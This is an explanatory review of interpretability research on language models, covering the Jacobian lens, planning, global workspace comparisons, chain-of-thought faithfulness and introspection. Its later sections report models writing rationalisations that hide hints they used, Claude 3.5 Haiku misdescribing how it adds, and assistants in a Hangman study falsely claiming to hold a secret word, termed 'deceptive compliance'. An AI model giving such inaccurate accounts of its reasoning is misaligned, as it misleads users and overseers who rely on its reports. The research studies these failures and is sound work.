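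To find out how much depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still write its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that need an intermediate fact fell almost to zero. The model still classified the sentiment of a text, extracted answers from passages and did well on a large multiple-choice exam, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning.

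Performance held up on the multiple-choice exam, which includes many factual questions, but dropped sharply on trivia questions where the model had to produce the answer itself. It is therefore unclear whether the model could still name the capital of France. The drop on trivia is what one would expect if the model prepares its answers in the J-space, but removing ten directions everywhere also removes much else that the model has worked out about a question.

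### A disposition, a plan or an association

Some words appear in the lens only because they are associated with the text. After Sonnet 4.5 had read just the word "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already contained "whale", "swimming" and "submarine". After a few animals, it contained nearly all of the 80 in the list, including those the model hadn't reached. The model is very unlikely to have been planning to write them all. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result as the model representing the category through its members.

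Nanda gives a similar explanation for facts. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", earlier research suggests that a model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the text indicates that a sport is needed. In the same way, "Paris" might appear above "France" in any sentence about France, even a question about its currency. The word would be available early, but as one of several facts about the country and not as the answer to a question. Finding "Paris" at the question mark would be more informative, particularly if it disappeared when the question was about the currency instead.

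The method selects lens directions for their average effect on what the model writes, but a direction that usually promotes a word can also help the model avoid it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower" and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the direction for "France" in the lower layers of the J-space's range made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. In higher layers, removing the direction made "France" less likely under both instructions. The direction seems to reflect an intention to write the word in the higher layers, while in the lower layers the model also uses it to recognise what it should not write.

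The best evidence of a plan in these experiments comes from a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already listed "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. This result fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, as does the earlier result with "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

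But the researchers applied the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". Adding "light" at that point might favour "morning" just because the two words often go together. Editing only the line break would better test whether the model had settled on the ending before it began the line. Nanda found the couplet persuasive, although the poetry experiments didn't replicate on Qwen. Even if the model clearly plans an ending, it may not be committed to it, since the lens ranks many words at once and the model may have another rhyme available.

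### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues chose many of their tests based on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. The theory describes the human brain as a collection of specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. The workspace holds very little at a time.

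One way the J-space resembles such a workspace is that many different computations can use the same entry. The same edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, takes this as evidence that all the answers draw on one shared representation, since changing one of several independent copies could have altered only one answer. The swaps did not work for every category. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words and in 76 of 192 overall.

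Another resemblance is how the model resolves an ambiguous input. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and inserted the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the lowest layers, the activations reflected the proportions, but from about layer 38 they were usually close to those for one country or the other. Neuroscientists think information enters the workspace in people in a similarly abrupt way, which they call ignition.

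Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the work a landmark in consciousness research but also list differences between the model and the brain. The estimate of 25 active concepts is much higher than the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold. However, many of the 25 are near-synonyms, and later tests put the number of unrelated ideas at about six. More important here, loops in the brain can keep ideas active in the human workspace, whereas a model has to rebuild an idea at each new position or use attention to retrieve it from an earlier one. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that the model's successive layers and its processing of its own output may partly make up for this.

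Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks recurrent loops and that they haven't found the separate specialised modules the theory describes. They take no position on whether a model has subjective experiences.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Eleos AI, accept that some representations in these models are unusually available for report and reasoning, but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single workspace. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it may not be surprising that these directions affect many parts of the network. They might do so through unrelated mechanisms, one useful for arithmetic and another for creative writing. One can still test whether the model uses an answer such as "Paris" without knowing whether all the directions the lens selects belong to one system.

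### From single words to sentences

The Jacobian lens can only list single tokens, but many answers take several. "Photosynthesis", for example, appears as "phot". The lens also doesn't show how the listed words relate to each other. If it listed "capital", "Paris" and "Lyon", a reader couldn't tell which city the model took to be the capital. Gurnee and colleagues also couldn't make sense of some lists, and they say the lack of readable words in the first third of the layers may be a fault of the lens.

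They tried a partial remedy called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, and derived a direction from the average activations at the end of those passages. The method works for longer words and names. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" direction during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the model's answer from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips intermediate steps and gives the answer too early.

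Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, describes a method that produces whole sentences. It uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, receives one of its activation vectors, a, and writes a description of it, d. The third, the reconstructor, sees only d and produces a vector â. Training adjusts the second and third copies so that â comes as close as possible to a:

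a → d → â

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method relies instead on how well the activation vector can be reconstructed from the text. If the text contains enough information to rebuild the vector, it presumably captures much of what the vector encodes.

When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) as it wrote a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had written it. The couplet Gurnee and colleagues quote is the one about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it during training and recalled the ending instead of composing it. The model would encode "rabbit" in advance either way, but recalling a familiar line doesn't show that it can plan a new one.

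The verbaliser is also a language model that can rhyme. If the activation encoded only that the first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser might add "rabbit" itself, just as a probe might supply the capital after detecting the country. Training discourages this only insofar as the extra word makes the reconstruction worse. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, because the two copies are trained together, the reconstructor can adapt to statements that have no basis in the activation, as long as they help it rebuild the vector.

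Some details in the descriptions are made up. For example, one description included phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the context, but they did not appear there. Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false claim about what the model was planning would be much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

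Other methods don't always support these descriptions. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers also applied the Jacobian lens at a single layer, and it listed nothing specifically Russian at those early positions. Either the lens missed something that no single token expresses, or the descriptions included a guess.

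## Written reasoning and the model's reports about itself

A language model may already have its answer when it finishes reading the question, and then write a chain of thought to fit, even though the text appears to show how it reached that answer. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning*. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning need not contain anything false, just as a person who already knows that Paris is the capital of France can still give good reasons for thinking so.

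### Interfering with the reasoning

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same, it evidently didn't depend on the part they had removed or changed. In some cases, larger models gave final answers that didn't depend on their written reasoning.

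Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that it can be better for a model to ignore its written reasoning. If a question is easy enough to answer in one forward pass and someone has planted a mistake in the reasoning, a helpful model should still give the right answer, even though the reasoning is then unfaithful.

These tests also reveal little about when a model arrives at its answer. A model that gives the same answer after researchers delete its reasoning may have had that answer from the start, or may work it out only when they ask for it.

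In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues pushed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for instance by arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always (A). The models often chose (A) and justified it with plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in questions for models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In many of their settings, models that used a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model can be biased without any hint. When they asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, models tended to favour the same "yes" or "no" both times and gave reasons for each answer.

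Maar and colleagues count such results as evidence of planning. They argue that a model must already represent the suggested answer before it writes a rationalisation, and that the reasoning then leads up to the answer as "an" leads up to "elephant". That may be right, but the hint stays in the context throughout, so it could push each step towards the suggested answer even if the model had not chosen an answer at the start. Finding the suggested answer in the activations would also be unsurprising, since the hint is part of the prompt.

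Lindsey and colleagues traced one case of this kind inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked the model to check a calculation that multiplied a cosine by 5, and mentioned having got 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8. Its features indicated that it got this value by dividing the user's 4 by 5. It therefore used the answer before writing the step that was supposed to produce it, although the user had supplied that answer.

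### The answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues looked for answers that the models had found themselves. They used two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, all from 2024, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers. The models had to decide, for example, whether it is an anachronism for someone at the battle of Iwo Jima to speak into an iPhone, or which of three books is on the left. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the colon.

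Their probe was very simple. From 500 questions, they took the average activation where the model went on to answer yes and subtracted the average where it went on to answer no:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score for a new question was the cosine similarity between its activation and w. The options (A) and (B) came in random order, so the probe had to predict the content of the answer rather than its letter. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either three dots or a version that pointed to the wrong answer.

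| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 90% | 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 78% | 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

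The probe did best where written reasoning made no difference to accuracy, and worst on logic, where reasoning helped most. The other models showed a similar pattern, with AUROCs on logic of only 0.69 to 0.78.

On the anachronism questions, the probe's AUROC of 0.999 implies that Gemma's activations encoded the answers it was going to give, including the wrong ones. Gemma got about 12% of these questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUROC of roughly 0.88. Cox and colleagues also sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.7, so no probe could have predicted the answers this well if runs from the same colon had often ended differently. Gemma's answers to these questions were apparently almost fixed before it wrote its first step, which one could check by sampling several replies to each question.

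Even so, misleading reasoning overturned most of those answers. The researchers had GPT-5 make small changes to Gemma's own reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Gemma's own continuations may nearly always agree, but a different argument in its context can still change its answer.

The test with dots and the probe sometimes give different results. On sports, the probe predicted Gemma's answers well, yet the model changed half of them when it had to answer without reasoning, about as many as if it had guessed. So a model may encode an answer without being able to give it straight away. On logic, the opposite happened with Gemma 2 2B, which kept 98% of its answers without the reasoning even though the probe's AUROC was only 0.69. Either the model worked out those answers after the colon, or it encoded them in a form that this simple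 probe missed.

### Whether the model uses the early answer

To test whether the model uses w, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This changed the answer more often than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, but under steering it accepted the sentence and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In another, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

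Cox and colleagues argue that, in the reply about limes, steering affected the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, so the vector may simply have made "no" more likely at that point. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Steering also seems to have damaged the reasoning in many cases. In a random sample of 200 steered replies, the language model they used as a judge labelled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

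They describe w as a direction for a general concept such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer, rather than as a record of "my answer is A". This explanation is reasonable for yes/no questions, but no such general concept would be enough to infer an answer like "Paris", which limits what the result can show about answers of that kind.

Cox and colleagues got weaker results for GPT-OSS 20B, the only model they tested that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had barely more effect than a random vector, even on anachronisms. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought and rely more on its tokens, though their steering method may have been too weak. Findings from models without this training may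 therefore not apply to current reasoning models.

### Why hard questions need written steps

Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the logic questions was 24 percentage points higher when it reasoned in writing. Many of the answers it gave this way must have come from the written steps, which allow more successive steps than fit in one forward pass.

Suppose a model has to multiply 38 by 47. If it first writes "38 × 40 = 1520" and "38 × 7 = 266", it only has to add 1520 and 266 to get 1786. Attention can retrieve both numbers from the text, so the model doesn't have to store them in any other form or recalculate them.

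Writing a number also fixes a value that the activations had left uncertain. If the model gives "1520" a probability of 0.9 and "1420" a probability of 0.1, and the software draws "1420", every later step will have 1420 in its context. Later steps may correct the mistake, or they may lead to the wrong product, 1686. If one unlucky draw can change the final answer, the model had not already settled on the correct product at the start.

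The private notes that made models consistent in Hangman work the same way. Baldelli and colleagues print one written by GPT-OSS 120B, which lists the secret word "planet", its length, the lives remaining and the letters guessed so far.

Later steps can use the activations at each written token as well as the words themselves. The activations at "1520" might already contain information about 266. So a chain of thought can be accurate and still leave out part of the calculation.

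Whether the answer comes before the written reasoning also depends on how strongly the model initially favours that answer. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when their initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak. Researchers who treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning may therefore be measuring the model's confidence instead.

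Cox and colleagues add that post-hoc reasoning can be efficient. A confident model gains little by deriving its answer again, and if it makes a mistake partway through, it may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake. But post-hoc reasoning is harmful when the first answer is wrong.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen, Pan and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts from a reasoning model's activations whether an intermediate answer is correct, and used it to stop the reasoning early. Because the probe evaluates an answer the model has already reached, it doesn't show that the model represented the answer before reasoning. Kirin found a signal before any stated answer, but a separate language model could predict correctness about as well from the text.

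### A word the model did not choose

One could also ask a model what it was going to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets criteria for a genuine report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That dependence must also run through the model's activations. A model that infers what it was thinking from its own earlier replies doesn't qualify, because any other reader could do the same. Lindsey adds that the model should register the state before putting it into words, but none of the experiments demonstrates this directly.

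One experiment tests whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else inserted into its reply. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as one about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. Before the model could answer, Lindsey filled in its reply with a random word such as "bread", then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually replied that it had been an accident.

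Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the activations at the sentence's tokens, before the planted reply. To compute this vector, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) was more likely to accept "bread" as the word it had meant. In the published examples, it also made up a reason the word had come to mind, much as people in choice-blindness experiments explain choices they didn't make.

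Each condition used 50 pairs of sentences and planted words. Lindsey plots how often models disowned the word but doesn't list the figures. The rate fell furthest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the other seven Claude models tested, from 2024 and 2025, showed a smaller effect. Lindsey used a vector for an unrelated word as a control, to check that the effect depended on the match with the planted word. Adding the matching vector only at the user's follow-up question did not make Opus 4.1 disown the word less often.

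That last result shows that the model was drawing on an earlier state when it judged whether it had meant to say "bread", since the concept had to be in the activations before the planted word. But it may not have found an intention there. The vector covered the tokens of the sentence, and could have made the sentence seem partly about bread. A model that only worked out again what word the sentence might suggest would then accept "bread" too. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the vector probably hadn't replaced the text, but it could have changed what the model associated with the sentence. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from recomputing the likely word from the raw text to looking up a prediction stored earlier.

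The model's usual denial is weak evidence of memory, since anyone can see that "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting. It would be harder to disown a word that fits the sentence but that the model was unlikely to choose.

### Noticing a concept and naming it

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the inserted concept, then name it correctly. At the best layer and insertion strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without one. With vectors inserted, Opus 4.1 still answered no to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the vectors didn't simply make it more inclined to say yes.

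Most trials failed. In one that used a vector for "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The concept was affecting what it wrote, but the model didn't report it.

Other researchers have repeated this detection test, but not the planted-word test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated it in large open models, which could detect that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also lists a replication by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model, in which the inserted concept shifted the scores towards "yes".

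The ability seems to depend heavily on training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that it emerges after the initial training on text, and that detection improves by about 50% when researchers remove the directions in the activations associated with refusing requests. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model's tendency to avoid talking about itself. In 2026, Rivera and Africa trained models specifically for the task. Their best results were 95.5% for detecting a concept and 71.2% for naming one not used in training, with no false alarms.

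In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named inserted concepts in most trials, but its task was easier because the researchers had already written the start of its reply, including the claim that it had detected a thought. The model only had to name the thought. With nothing inserted, its most likely choice was "elephant". When the researchers added a lens direction such as "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning when it had to name the thought and didn't mention it earlier in the reply. Evidently, a direction can be present in the activations without being mentioned until it is relevant to a question.

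The same researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", it named rugby as the sport it had thought of. This result shows that the report depends on the model's internal state. Because they swapped the directions at every position, including the one just before the answer, the result doesn't show that the model had chosen a sport before it replied.

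### How Claude 3.5 Haiku explains a sum

A model's report of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced the features that led to "95". Some features approximated the sum. Others computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, these two results determined the answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

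The model could learn that explanation from the many people who have written it down. It learned to add by whatever method reduced its loss during training, and training doesn't require the explanation to match the method. If the model had written out the addition digit by digit, the same explanation might have been correct.

The model answered correctly and was wrong only about its method. But a claim such as "I had the rhyme in mind before I started the line" also describes a method. A model could produce it because poets often say such things, whether or not its activations encoded the rhyme at the line break.

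### Admitting that there was no word

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in the public apps for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three assistants said they had a word in mind, printed blanks for it and answered whether it contained an A. The user then asked them to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation, and to admit that they didn't "have" it if they couldn't see it. All three admitted that they didn't have one. GPT-5.1 described its earlier claim as "role-play, not an actual stored state", and Sonnet 4.5 said it would be making up the pattern as the game went on.

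Baldelli and colleagues call this behaviour "deceptive compliance", because none of the assistants mentioned the problem until the user challenged them. The admissions are probably true in substance, given how badly models without their earlier reasoning did when the researchers replayed games. But they are weak evidence as self-reports, because the user all but told the assistants what to say and assumed that a word missing from the visible conversation didn't exist. A useful control would be to give an assistant a private note containing its word and send it the same message. If it still denied having a word, its denials wouldn't be evidence about its state.

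Gemini 3's admission was also wrong. In its reasoning on each turn, it had picked a definite word, first "GALAXY" and then "JUNGLE", but it wrote that it had been checking the user's letter against any word that fitted the blanks. That reasoning had since been deleted, so it could only construct an explanation from the visible game and what it had learned about how language models work.
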